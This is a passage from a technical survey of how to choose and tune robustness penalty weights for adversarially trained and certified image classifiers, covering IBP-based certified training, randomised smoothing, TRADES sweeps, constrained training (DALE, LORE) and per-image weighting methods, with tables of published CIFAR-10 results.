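Networks trained on tighter bounds usually turn out worse than those trained on looser ones. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to the loosest bounds being relatively smooth and continuous, which makes them easier to train on. Tighter methods are more useful after training. For example, a complete verifier splits uncertain ReLUs into their two linear pieces and bounds each case until it finds a proof or a counterexample. Its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so evaluators set a time limit and count unfinished images as uncertified.

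Networks trained only on attacks are usually too hard to verify. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a seven-layer network with PGD on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. It kept 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, but their verifier could not certify any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each.

### Mixing the clean loss with the bound

Early IBP training minimised a mixture of the two losses:

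(1 − κ) · L(x) + κ · L_ver(x).

If the penalty is the difference L_ver − L, β equals κ, as in the earlier mixtures of clean and attacked loss. Both the radius and κ start at zero and rise during training. De Palma and colleagues say that κ ended at 0.5 in the original 2018 recipe by Gowal and colleagues, whereas *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes the clean loss as disappearing completely.

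Training needs the gradual start because intervals are enormous in an untrained network. If a layer has 512 inputs and the usual random starting weights, the absolute weights leading into each unit add up to about 25, so the layer makes the intervals about 25 times as wide. Even if ReLUs then halve the width, six such layers widen the intervals about four million times. L_ver is then huge and depends very little on the image, and the quickest way to lower it is to shrink the weights until the network barely responds to its input. At a radius of zero, each interval is a single point and L_ver equals the clean loss. Raising the radius slowly lets the network learn to classify before the bounds dominate the loss, and a small initial κ has a similar effect.

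Gowal and colleagues' method needed hundreds of epochs for this increase. In 2021, Shi and colleagues introduced smaller starting weights and an extra penalty on growing intervals. These changes shortened the schedule and removed the need to raise κ, but the radius still has to rise gradually. De Palma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs begin with one epoch of ordinary training and then increase the radius over 80 epochs.

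### From attack loss to bound loss with one coefficient

The attack loss L(x′) is too low and L_ver is too high, so a loss between them may work better than either. De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if a single coefficient α moves it continuously upwards from the attack loss at α = 0 to L_ver at α = 1. They keep α constant throughout training and propose three versions:

- MTL-IBP averages the two losses, (1 − α) · L(x′) + α · L_ver.
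- CC-IBP averages the logit gaps under attack with their lower bounds, then computes the loss.
- Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the two losses.

An earlier method, SABR, also fits the definition. It computes IBP bounds on a small box around the attacked input, and α sets the size of the box relative to the full radius.

The same α has a different strength in each version. In the example above, the attack loss is 0.313 and L_ver is 2.127. Setting α = 0.01 raises the loss by 0.018 in MTL-IBP, 0.008 in CC-IBP and 0.006 in Exp-IBP. The values of α that De Palma and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 are larger in the versions where α has less effect: 0.004 in MTL-IBP, 0.01 in CC-IBP and 0.095 in Exp-IBP.

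Clean accuracy falls steadily as α rises, but certified accuracy under a complete verifier may rise and then fall. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for pairs of coefficients from the validation study.

| Radius | Method | α | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | 0.003 | 81.93% | 61.12% |
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | 0.01 | 79.95% | 63.70% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.003 | 79.86% | 62.43% |
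| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.007 | 79.26% | 63.33% |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP | 0.5 | 53.62% | 35.11% |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP | 0.7 | 51.45% | 35.29% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 0.4 | 57.23% | 33.47% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 0.7 | 51.95% | 35.01% |

For CC-IBP at 2/255, the larger coefficient raised certified accuracy by 2.58 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.98 points. At 8/255, it raised certified accuracy by only 0.18 points, which is less than the usual difference between runs, and lowered clean accuracy by 2.17 points.

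The best coefficient α depends on the verifier as well as the radius. De Palma and colleagues' main CC-IBP model at 2/255 had 63.78% certified accuracy under a complete verifier, 52.37% under bounds that take less compute, and 0% under IBP alone. A developer with only enough compute for IBP would need a much larger α. At 8/255, where their α was 0.5, IBP alone certified 34.02% of images and the complete verifier certified 35.27%.

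Using an attack in the loss matters most at the smaller radius, 2/255. When De Palma and colleagues replaced the attacked input with the clean one and raised α to compensate, CC-IBP's certified accuracy at that radius dropped to 38.80%, with 82.12% clean accuracy. At 8/255, the same change gave 33.21% certified and 57.95% clean accuracy, close to SABR at α = 0.4. The older mixture of clean loss and bound loss is therefore fairly competitive at 8/255 once α is constant and tuned.

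The coefficient α has to be tuned on clean and certified accuracy rather than on how closely the training loss matches the true worst-case loss. De Palma and colleagues estimated the worst-case loss with a complete verifier. For CC-IBP at 2/255, α = 0.003 gave the closest match, but α = 0.01 gave a slightly higher sum of clean and certified accuracy.

### Results with equal tuning

Many papers on certified training compared a newly tuned method with older published numbers. Mao and colleagues instead retrained the main methods, using the same seven-layer network, verifier and systematic tuning procedure for each. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

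| Method | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% |

At 8/255, MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in certified accuracy shrank from 0.47 points in the original papers to 0.13. At 2/255, it shrank from 10.39 points to 8.42, which is still large. MTL-IBP's clean accuracy at 8/255 was almost six points higher than IBP's, so the newer method's advantage there is mostly on unmodified images.

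The guarantee comes with much lower clean accuracy at the larger radius. The same network trained with PGD at 8/255 had 78.71% clean accuracy and 35.93% under AutoAttack. SABR's accuracy under a comparably strong attack was 36.11%, almost all of it certified, but its clean accuracy was 26 points lower. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, where the task is easy for the network, MTL-IBP's clean accuracy was only 0.32 points below that of ordinary training.

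Kaulen and colleagues object that Mao and colleagues still tuned each method to a single trade-off, often one that favoured certified accuracy. They instead searched for each method's Pareto front, the models whose clean accuracy cannot rise without lowering certified accuracy. They varied the mixing weight together with the training radius, learning rate, schedule and other settings. Most methods produced models that beat their own published results on both measures. Recent progress again looked smaller than the original papers had claimed, especially at large radii. SABR was generally strongest where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy was high, so a comparison at a single trade-off can favour either method.

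De Palma (2026) tries to recover some of the lost clean accuracy by adding a second penalty, which keeps the certified model's internal features close to those of an adversarially trained network. De Palma reports significantly better trade-offs as a result.

### Randomised smoothing

The methods above certify the network itself. Randomised smoothing certifies a vote. At test time, the developer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p, and p exceeds one half, no change with a Euclidean length below

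σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the vote. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so the radius is 0.32 at σ = 0.25 and 0.64 at σ = 0.5. The usual procedure estimates p from 100,000 noisy copies and has a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate.

Smoothing works with any architecture, but its certificates are strongest under the Euclidean norm. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74, so certifying a maximum-norm radius of 8/255 would take a very large σ.

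The noise level, σ, sets the strength. A larger σ increases the radius for a given p, but it makes the noisy copies harder to classify, which lowers both p and clean accuracy. A consistency penalty provides a second strength setting. Jeong and Shin's 2020 version penalises the KL divergence between the average prediction over several noisy copies and the prediction on each copy. It also penalises uncertainty in the average, since a model could otherwise minimise the KL term by being equally unsure about every copy.

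In *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023) compared smoothing with and without this penalty on CIFAR-10 at matched clean accuracy. They measured the average certified radius, counting the radius as zero for misclassified images.

| Clean accuracy | σ, no penalty | Average radius | σ, with penalty | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
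| about 74% | 0.30 | 0.455 | 0.25 | 0.545 |
| 64–65% | 0.50 | 0.508 | 0.48 | 0.707 |
| about 60% | 0.62 | 0.527 | 0.57 | 0.734 |
| 50–51% | 0.84 | 0.513 | 0.81 | 0.762 |
| about 46% | 1.00 | 0.492 | 1.00 | 0.762 |

Without the penalty, adding noise stopped increasing the average radius at a σ of about 0.6, but with it the radius kept rising until clean accuracy was about 55% and then stayed level.

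The noise level can also be adjusted after training, whereas changing the penalty weight requires retraining. Nandi and colleagues tested an unpenalised network trained at σ = 1.00 with σ lowered to 0.80. Clean accuracy rose from 45.90% to 47.00%, and the average radius rose from 0.492 to 0.531.

They also varied the weight β of their own consistency penalty from 0 to 24, keeping the noise levels fixed. They trained on the sum of Gaussian and uniform noise and penalised the KL divergence between the prediction under this combined noise and the prediction under each kind separately. The table gives the average radius under the Euclidean norm for nine of the 13 settings.

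| β | Clean accuracy | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.0% | 0.570 |
| 2 | 60.4% | 0.714 |
| 4 | 58.2% | 0.749 |
| 6 | 55.2% | 0.751 |
| 8 | 52.6% | 0.749 |
| 12 | 55.4% | 0.750 |
| 16 | 52.0% | 0.737 |
| 20 | 51.6% | 0.751 |
| 24 | 9.4% | 0.215 |

Almost all of the improvement in radius came by β = 4, where clean accuracy had fallen by 3.8 points. Raising β from 4 to 20 hardly changed the radius and lowered clean accuracy by another 6.6 points. The sweep used only 500 test images, so differences of two or three points between neighbouring rows may be due to chance. Nandi and colleagues found that weights of 2 to 4 worked best in their main experiments.

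At β = 24, the network appears to have given every image the same label, like the constant classifier in the stripe example. Clean accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. If all 100,000 noisy copies of an image get the same label, the certified radius reaches its maximum of 3.81σ, or 2.29 at the σ of 0.60 used for testing. Multiplying 2.29 by the 9.4% of images classified correctly gives 0.215, the average radius in the table, so every one of those images must have had the maximum radius.

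## How should a single fixed weight be chosen?

The best penalty weight has depended on the penalty, the network, the amount of data and the attack, so a published β is only a starting point. A developer with a new task has to compare several weights, and can do so in six steps.

1. Fix the threat model: the norm, the radius and what the attacker knows.
2. Decide how much clean accuracy the application can afford to lose, before seeing any results.
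3. Set aside some of the training images for validation and leave the test images alone.
4. Train one model at each weight on a logarithmic grid, such as 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16.
5. Measure clean and robust accuracy on the validation images, using AutoAttack or an attack of similar strength.
6. Retrain at the most promising weights with several random seeds and plot average clean accuracy against average robust accuracy. From the Pareto front, choose the most robust model whose loss of clean accuracy is acceptable, and run the test images once, on that model.

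The grid is logarithmic because equal steps would waste runs. When Zhang and colleagues swept β for TRADES on CIFAR-10 in 2019, going from 0.1 to 0.2 raised robust accuracy by 11.18 points and going from 4 to 5 raised it by 0.39. Factors of ten are a sensible starting point for an unfamiliar penalty, since published weights range from 0.2 for GradAlign to 20,000 for one use of CURE. If the best weight is at one end of the grid, the grid needs to extend further in that direction.

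Reruns at the same weight typically differ by a few tenths of a point. If their standard deviation is 0.3 points, each weight needs about five runs for a 0.4-point difference between two weights' averages to be twice its standard error.

The plot alone can rule out some weights. For the narrowest network that Wu and colleagues trained, β = 9 gave higher clean and robust accuracy than every larger weight, so there is no reason to use a larger one. In the 2019 sweep, however, every increase in β lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy, so all ten weights are on the front and the choice depends entirely on what the developer wants.

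### The criterion decides the answer

Many papers combine the two accuracies into one score. The table compares two such scores with robust accuracy alone on the upper half of the 2019 sweep.

| β | Mean of clean and robust | Harmonic mean | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.85 | 59.04 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 66.72 | 61.59 | 48.22 |
| 3 | **66.75** | 62.38 | 49.67 |
| 4 | 66.58 | **62.57** | 50.25 |
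| 5 | 66.18 | 62.53 | **50.64** |

The mean is highest at β = 3, the harmonic mean at 4 and robust accuracy at 5. A developer who needs at least 85% clean accuracy would pick 2. The margins for the mean and harmonic mean are only 0.03 and 0.04 points, so another set of random seeds could reverse either result.

The ordinary mean has a concrete interpretation. If attackers alter a share q of the inputs that the model will see, its expected accuracy is

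(1 − q) · clean accuracy + q · robust accuracy,

and the mean is the case q = 50%. Raising β is worthwhile when q is larger than the clean points lost divided by the sum of the clean points lost and the robust points gained. In this sweep, going from 1 to 2 pays off when q is above 34%, from 2 to 3 above 49%, from 3 to 4 above 61%, and from 4 to 5 above 75%. A developer who expects attacks on one input in ten has no reason to use any of these weights, unless errors under attack do more harm than ordinary errors.

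The harmonic mean is 2cr/(c + r), where c is clean accuracy and r is robust accuracy. Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*, prefer it because it penalises inflating clean accuracy at the expense of robustness. Its derivatives imply that one point of robust accuracy counts as much as (c/r)² points of clean accuracy, which is 2.7 points at β = 4. This ratio also depends on the attack used for testing, because a stronger attack lowers r and makes each robust point count for more. Choosing the weight from a stated tolerance or an expected share of attacks is easier to defend, since either can come from the application.

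### Mistakes that favour the wrong weight

Selecting β on the test images makes the chosen weight look better than it is. If ten weights are equally good and their results vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the highest result will be about 0.46 points above the true value on average. That is more than squared error's 0.30-point gain over the KL divergence under AutoAttack in Pang and colleagues' TRADES comparison. Zhang and colleagues also ran their sweep on test images. Their later default of 6 was not among the ten weights they tested, although they report that any value from 1 to 10 gave both high robustness and high accuracy.

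A weak attack can hide the benefit of a larger weight, as the Carlini–Wagner attack did on Zhang and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network. The table gives the same network's accuracy under four other attacks.

| Attack | β = 1 | β = 6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.14% | 56.61% | +7.47 |
| MI-FGSM (iterated FGSM with momentum) | 51.26% | 57.95% | +6.69 |
| DeepFool | 59.10% | 61.38% | +2.28 |
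| L-BFGS | 84.41% | 81.58% | −2.83 |

The apparent gain from β = 6 shrinks as the attack gets weaker, and under L-BFGS it becomes a loss. The results of a PGD sweep also need to be confirmed with AutoAttack, because small weights may lead to gradient masking.

The stopping rule matters because a larger β counteracts the decline in robust accuracy late in training. A sweep that keeps each run's final parameters is therefore likely to favour larger weights than one that keeps each run's best checkpoint. Either rule can be reasonable, but the comparison has to use the same one for every weight and method, and checkpoints have to be chosen on validation images.

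Tuning a new penalty while leaving the old one at its default gives the new one an unfair advantage. If the new method gets eleven runs and TRADES gets one, at β = 6, the new method will usually win even if the two are equally good. A fair comparison gives both methods the same number of runs and compares their whole fronts.

Takahashi and colleagues show how shared settings can decide a ranking. They train a small network to imitate two larger ones, a robust teacher and an ordinary teacher, and compare it with an earlier method that uses only the robust teacher. They used two training set-ups that differ in which parameters get weight decay and in the number of attack steps. One of their two-teacher methods led the earlier method by 0.29 points on the harmonic mean under AutoAttack in the first set-up, but trailed it by 0.08 in the second. When each method used its better set-up, the lead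 was 0.20 points. The main comparison used the earlier method's penalty weights throughout, so tuning them separately for each method might change the ranking again.

### Searching over the weight and the radius together

The best β can change with the training radius, so a sweep at one radius may miss a better combination. Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, searched over both the training radius and the share s of each batch that they replaced with attacked copies. On average, this replacement gives the usual mixture of clean and attacked loss, so s is the penalty weight β on the difference in loss.

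They trained a small network on MNIST and a 32-layer ResNet on SVHN, using ten values of s and five radii, with ten runs of each combination. They then tested every model with PGD at a fixed radius, 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 for SVHN. Robust accuracy rose as s and the training radius increased, then dropped sharply. The most robust settings differed between the datasets, and robust accuracy on SVHN had several separate peaks and valleys.

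Duesterwald and colleagues conclude that no single setting works everywhere. They attribute the sharp drops to networks too small to fit strongly attacked images, and note that another group had trained a wider ResNet on SVHN with every image attacked at a radius of 0.047. Their explanation agrees with Wu and colleagues' later finding that wider networks do better with larger weights. The study used a different network for each dataset, so it can't separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture. Either way, copying the MNIST settings to SVHN would have given poor results.

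The automatic search used an accuracy budget, the largest acceptable drop in clean accuracy compared with ordinary training. It discarded every setting whose accuracy drop exceeded this budget and returned the most robust of the rest. The search methods tested were a regular grid, random sampling and the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE), which uses earlier results to predict which settings are worth trying next. TPE generally needed the fewest trials, although random sampling was better at the very start, and all three methods came close to their best results after about 50 settings.

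That comparison covers thousands of searches, too many to run by training models, so the results presumably come from a surface interpolated through the 50 trained combinations. A real search would be noisier. The table gives the settings that the grid search found after 50 trials.

| Dataset | Budget | Share attacked | Training radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
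| MNIST | none | 0.86 | 0.49 | 97.4% | 93.4% |
| MNIST | 1.6 points | 0.49 | 0.22 | 98.0% | 92.7% |
| SVHN | none | 0.48 | 0.049 | 70.9% | 40.0% |
| SVHN | 14 points | 0.22 | 0.032 | 85.6% | 38.3% |

On SVHN, giving up 1.7 points of robust accuracy recovered 14.7 points of clean accuracy, a trade-off that a search for robustness alone would have missed. Without a budget, the best training radius was about 1.6 times the test radius on both datasets, which a sweep of β at the test radius could not have found. These figures come from PGD attacks, so the best settings might change under a stronger attack. With very tight budgets, random sampling and TPE sometimes found no acceptable setting and had to be rerun.

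### Setting a tolerance and letting training find the weight

An accuracy budget filters models after training. Constrained training puts the limit into the training problem itself. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, ask for the most robust model whose average clean loss is at most a tolerance ρ. In terms of a standard loss L and a penalty R, the problem is to

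minimise the average of R, subject to average L ≤ ρ.

The usual way to handle such a limit is to form the Lagrangian,

average R + ν · (average L − ρ),

where ν is a dual variable, a weight of zero or more that rises while the limit is broken. Training alternates between two updates. The model's parameters move to lower the Lagrangian, and then ν moves according to

ν_new = max( 0, ν + η · (average L − ρ) ),

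with η as the dual step size. For a fixed ν, dividing the Lagrangian by ν gives L + (1/ν) · R plus a constant, so 1/ν plays the part of β.

For example, if ρ = 0.8, η = 0.001 and ν is currently 0.2, then β = 5. An average clean loss of 1.3 exceeds the tolerance by 0.5, so ν rises to 0.2005. After a hundred such steps, ν is 0.25 and β has fallen to 4, so clean images count for more in training. If the clean loss then drops below 0.8, ν starts to fall and β rises again. The weight can settle only where the clean loss equals the tolerance, or at ν = 0 if the model meets the tolerance even with the clean loss left out of the objective.

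In a well-behaved problem, loosening ρ by a small amount d lowers the smallest achievable penalty by about ν · d, where ν is the final value. A large final ν therefore means that a slightly looser tolerance would bring much more robustness.

*Position* (2025) argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning generally. The penalty weight determines which problem training solves, while the dual step size affects only how well training solves it. A poor step size therefore shows up as a missed target, but there is no such sign of a poor penalty weight. In one of the paper's examples, constrained training reached 84% accuracy at the required level, while the nearest fixed weight that met the requirement gave 74%. Constrained training took about 5% longer in one experiment and under 2% longer in another. The relative overhead should be smaller still with adversarial attacks, which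 neither experiment involved, because the attacks take up so much of the training time.

A tolerance can also describe models that no fixed weight selects. Suppose training can produce only three models:

| Model | Standard loss L | Penalty R |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.20 |

With a tolerance of ρ = 0.5, model B is the best choice, because C breaks the limit and A has a larger penalty. But B never has the lowest value of L + β · R, because it beats A only when β is above 1.87 and beats C only when β is below 0.48. A sweep of β, however fine, would jump from A to C at β = 1.

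A dual variable may not lead training to B either. Training still minimises a weighted sum at any moment, so ν could swing back and forth around the value at which A and C tie. Robey and colleagues prove that a solution of their problem nearly meets the tolerance on new data, but they assume a family of networks rich enough to approximate any average of two of its members. With a convex loss, that assumption rules out large dents like the one at B. The proof also assumes that training finds the exact minimum, which nobody can guarantee for a deep network.

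### Does the adjusted weight beat a fixed one?

Robey and colleagues tested their method, DALE, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In these experiments R is the KL divergence, as in TRADES, and the method adds random noise to the attack steps. They then switched off the dual update and trained with ν fixed at each of ten values from 0.1 to 1. The table shows some of the results with and without the dual update, along with their own run of TRADES. They measured robust accuracy under 20-step PGD.

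| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance ρ = 0.2 | 92.4% | 11.9% |
| Tolerance ρ = 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| Tolerance ρ = 0.7 | 85.3% | 50.3% |
| Tolerance ρ = 1.1 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| Fixed ν = 0.1 (β = 10) | 86.4% | 49.5% |
| Fixed ν = 0.2 (β = 5) | 86.8% | 49.3% |
| Fixed ν = 1 (β = 1) | 84.5% | 45.8% |
| TRADES (β = 6) | 80.7% | 49.6% |

The paper concludes that DALE's robustness depends on adjusting ν during training, but its results support this only weakly. Fixing ν at 0.1 gave higher clean and robust accuracy than adjusting it to meet the tolerance ρ = 0.5. That was also the smallest fixed ν tested, and robust accuracy was still rising as ν fell, so a fixed ν of 0.05 or 0.02 might have matched the most robust constrained models.

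Most of the lead over TRADES comes from something else. At ν = 0.2 the fixed-weight objective is nearly that of TRADES at β = 5, yet its clean accuracy is 6.1 points higher than that of TRADES at β = 6, with almost the same robust accuracy. Some other difference between the two implementations must account for most of that gap. TRADES was also run only at β = 6, while DALE was run at eleven tolerances. Training length is a less likely explanation. DALE trained for 200 epochs so that ν could settle before the first learning-rate drop, but the baselines performed almost the same with 120 epochs as with 200.

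The tolerance, ρ, also needed tuning. With ResNet-18, robust accuracy was highest at ρ = 1.1, the largest value tried. With ResNet-50, it was highest at 0.6, and fell from 52.0% there to 49.9% at 1.1. Choosing 0.5 in advance instead of 0.6 would have lowered ResNet-50's robust accuracy by 9.4 points and raised its clean accuracy by only 0.4.

### Constrained training of image encoders

Newer work applies the method to visual encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers (an embedding) for other systems to use. CLIP, a widely used encoder, places images close to text that describes them. An earlier method, FARE, makes CLIP more robust by training it to keep its embedding of each attacked image close to the original encoder's embedding of the clean image. FARE needs no labels, but clean accuracy can drop sharply early in training, especially at large radii.

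Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, add a limit on how far clean embeddings may move. If z₀ is the original embedding of a clean image and z is the new one, the constraint is

‖z − z₀‖² ≤ ρ · ‖z₀‖².

They enforce this limit with a separate dual variable for each image, set by a small network. Because the limit is relative to the length of z₀, it is equally strict for encoders with large and small embeddings. It also bounds the change in cosine similarity between the image and any text by 2√ρ. At ρ = 0.1, one of the values they used, that bound is 0.63 on a scale from −1 to 1, so it offers little protection by itself.

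On 13 datasets that the encoder had not been trained on, the original CLIP model averaged 64.0% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under attack at a radius of 4/255. After training at that radius, FARE reached 44.7% clean and 18.2% under attack, and LORE reached 50.2% and 22.5%. The attacks were two of the four in AutoAttack.

FARE has no separate term for clean images, so this comparison doesn't show whether a constraint is better than a tuned penalty. To test this, Khodabandeh and colleagues added the squared distance ‖z − z₀‖² to FARE's loss with a fixed weight. They swept the weight, trained ten LORE models with different values of ρ, and plotted both fronts. LORE had higher robust accuracy at similar or better clean accuracy. This is the right kind of comparison because it sweeps both methods' settings. But they found that separate dual variables for each image worked much better than a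 single shared one, so some of LORE's lead probably comes from varying the weight between images.

### What remains to be chosen

Constrained training replaces β with a tolerance, ρ, which the developer still has to choose. Developers usually know how much accuracy they can tolerate losing, but ρ limits a loss or a distance. For example, a model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.45 on every image has an average cross-entropy of 0.8, but it could classify all the images correctly or more than half of them incorrectly. In Robey and colleagues' experiments, models trained with ρ = 0.8 had a clean accuracy of about 84% or 85%, but another network or dataset would need its own trial runs. Because the limit applies to the training data, clean accuracy still has to be checked on validation images.

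The dual step size also needs a search. Robey and colleagues tried values between 0.0001 and 0.1 and chose 0.001. The starting value of ν must be chosen too. They started at zero, and *Position* points out that any other starting value is as arbitrary as a penalty weight, though training can correct it. LORE also requires choosing the number of parameter updates between dual updates and the design of the network that sets the dual variables, which Khodabandeh and colleagues call heuristic.

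The developer still chooses the penalty, the radius and the attack under either approach. Constrained training may save several runs if the developer has a firm limit on clean loss, and in Robey and colleagues' tests an epoch took no longer than one of TRADES. Without such a limit, the developer has to sweep ρ instead of β and choose from the resulting front in the same way.

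## Can the weight vary instead of being fixed?

Constrained training adjusts the weight β until the clean loss meets a tolerance. Developers can also vary the weight over the course of training, from image to image, according to the gradients in each batch, or after training has finished. They should compare all of these methods with a sweep of constant weights on the same training recipe. A method moves the Pareto front if it improves clean or robust accuracy without lowering the other, relative to the best constant weights. If it raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy, a different constant might have done the same.

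### Raising β during training

The simplest schedule raises β linearly from zero to its final value over the first T steps, then holds it there. This is meant to let the model learn to classify before the penalty restricts it. Whether the model needs that time depends on the form of the penalty.

Suppose a two-class model's score for the correct label is s · a on a clean image, where s = 0 means the model ignores its input, and an attack can lower that score by s · b. If the penalty is the difference between the attacked and clean loss, the objective near s = 0 falls at a rate of (a − βb)/2 as s grows. When βb is larger than a, the objective rises instead, and training pushes the model back towards ignoring its input. The KL penalty is about s²b²/8 near zero and has no slope at s = 0, so some growth in s always lowers the objective, which reaches its minimum at about s = 2a/(a² + βb²). With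 this penalty, a large β makes the model less confident but does not keep s at zero.

This agrees with practice. Certified training, where b is enormous at the start, needs the radius to increase gradually, while TRADES uses a constant β from the first batch.

There is little direct evidence that a rising β beats a well-chosen constant in image classification. Li and colleagues found that small weights led to gradient masking in TRADES, especially at a high learning rate, and a rising schedule combines a small weight with a high learning rate early in training. But Wu and colleagues traced the late decline in robust accuracy to falling stability, which is a reason to raise β late. In Robey and colleagues' constrained training, β falls instead of rising, with the dual variable starting at zero and β at infinity.

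A schedule adds almost no computing time, but its length and starting value need tuning. A schedule that rises to 6 over the first half of training has an average β of 4.5, so a fair test would compare it with constants of both 4.5 and 6. Without such a test, there is no good reason to expect a schedule to improve the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

### Images near the decision boundary

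Giving each image its own weight changes the objective to L(x) + β(x) · R(x). MART does this by weighting misclassified images more heavily. Researchers disagree about how to treat images that the model barely classifies correctly. GAIRAT and MAIL, both from 2021, give them more weight, while MMA and HAT reduce their perturbations or weights. *Robust Alignment* (Wang et al.) compiles published results for these methods on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, except that the rows for adversarial training and RAAT come from the paper's own runs.

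| Method | Images near the boundary | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | same as the rest | 56.56% | 25.02% |
| GAIRAT | more weight | 58.43% | 17.54% |
| MAIL | more weight | 60.74% | 22.44% |
| MMA | radius adapted to the margin | 60.60% | 18.40% |
| HAT | extra helper examples | 59.19% | 23.75% |
| RAAT | radius cut to a tenth | 58.53% | 25.65% |

GAIRAT, MAIL, MMA and HAT all had higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy than plain adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, GAIRAT was worse on both measures than adversarial training with weight averaging, with 78.70% clean accuracy against 83.50%, and 37.70% under AutoAttack against 49.89%. The training recipes differ between papers, but the 12-point gap under AutoAttack is hard to attribute to that alone.

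A possible reason is that GAIRAT gives less weight to images farther from the boundary. In the boundary-image experiment in *Robust Alignment*, robustness depended on full attacks on those images.

RAAT trains with the smaller radius for boundary images and adds its consistency penalty. In an ablation on CIFAR-10, each change alone improved both clean and robust accuracy, so the smaller radius does seem to improve the trade-off a little. Some of the gain may come from other images, though, because RAAT's loss uses the weak attack on every image that the weak attack defeats, including most images that the model already misclassifies. The method also takes more compute, because each image needs a weak attack as well as a full one.

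### Images that are hard to learn

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by how often a model had misclassified them during training. Removing the 10,000 hardest images from adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% and lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.71% and hardly changed clean accuracy.

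They argue that adversarial training can fit the hardest images only by memorising them. A model trained with the 5,000 hardest images included reached up to 100% accuracy on those images under attack, but a model trained without them reached about 0%. Ordinary training on only the 10,000 hardest images reached 77.60% clean accuracy on the test set. Adversarial training on the same images reached 19.92% clean accuracy and 8.68% robust accuracy, and the robust figure is below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes.

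Hard images evidently help clean accuracy, so Lee and colleagues keep them and soften their labels. Their method, DPLS, scales difficulty d from 0 to 1 and trains towards a probability of

1 − (1 − λ) · d

for the correct class, where λ is the target for the hardest image. With λ = 0.7, an image of difficulty 0.5 has a target of 0.85. Once the model gives the correct class that probability, training stops pushing its confidence higher. DPLS starts at epoch 90, ten epochs before the first drop in the learning rate, so it varies over time as well as by image.

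The table gives CIFAR-10 results for a WideResNet-28-10. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under adaptive auto attack (A³).

| Treatment of labels or images | Adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.19% / 51.80% | 85.66% / 54.08% |
| Hardest 10% removed | 86.44% / 52.56% | 84.07% / 54.64% |
| All labels softened equally | 86.96% / 51.99% | 86.32% / 54.02% |
| DPLS | 87.13% / 54.03% | 85.36% / 55.19% |

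In adversarial training, DPLS raised robust accuracy by 2.23 points with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Softening every label equally, by the average amount DPLS used, raised it by only 0.19 points, so concentrating the softening on hard images matters.

The advantage is smaller in stronger training recipes. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) shifts the network's parameters slightly in the direction that raises the attacked loss, and trains with the gradient computed at the shifted parameters. Adding DPLS to AWP raised accuracy under A³ by 0.55 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.42 points, which looks more like trading clean accuracy for robustness than improving the tradeoff. Testing with PGD exaggerates the benefit on SVHN, where adversarial training with DPLS had 76.53% accuracy under PGD but 42.01% under A³. DPLS adds little computing time, since it needs only a prediction on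 each clean image and one stored number per image. The developer still has to set λ for each dataset.

*Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Huang, Menkovski and colleagues, 2021) adjusts the perturbation pixel by pixel. A second network multiplies the attack's change to each pixel by a number between 0 and 1. It learns to keep the model's prediction close to its prediction on the fully attacked image while keeping the loss on the correct label low. Huang and colleagues argue that some attacks change what an image shows, which makes its label wrong. On MNIST, they report higher clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training, and a further gain in robustness from raising the training radius to 0.4. The argument about wrong labels is less convincing for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, because Yang and colleagues measured wide gaps between classes. Any gain there may come simply from weaker attacks. The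 method also has to train the second network.

### When the gradients conflict

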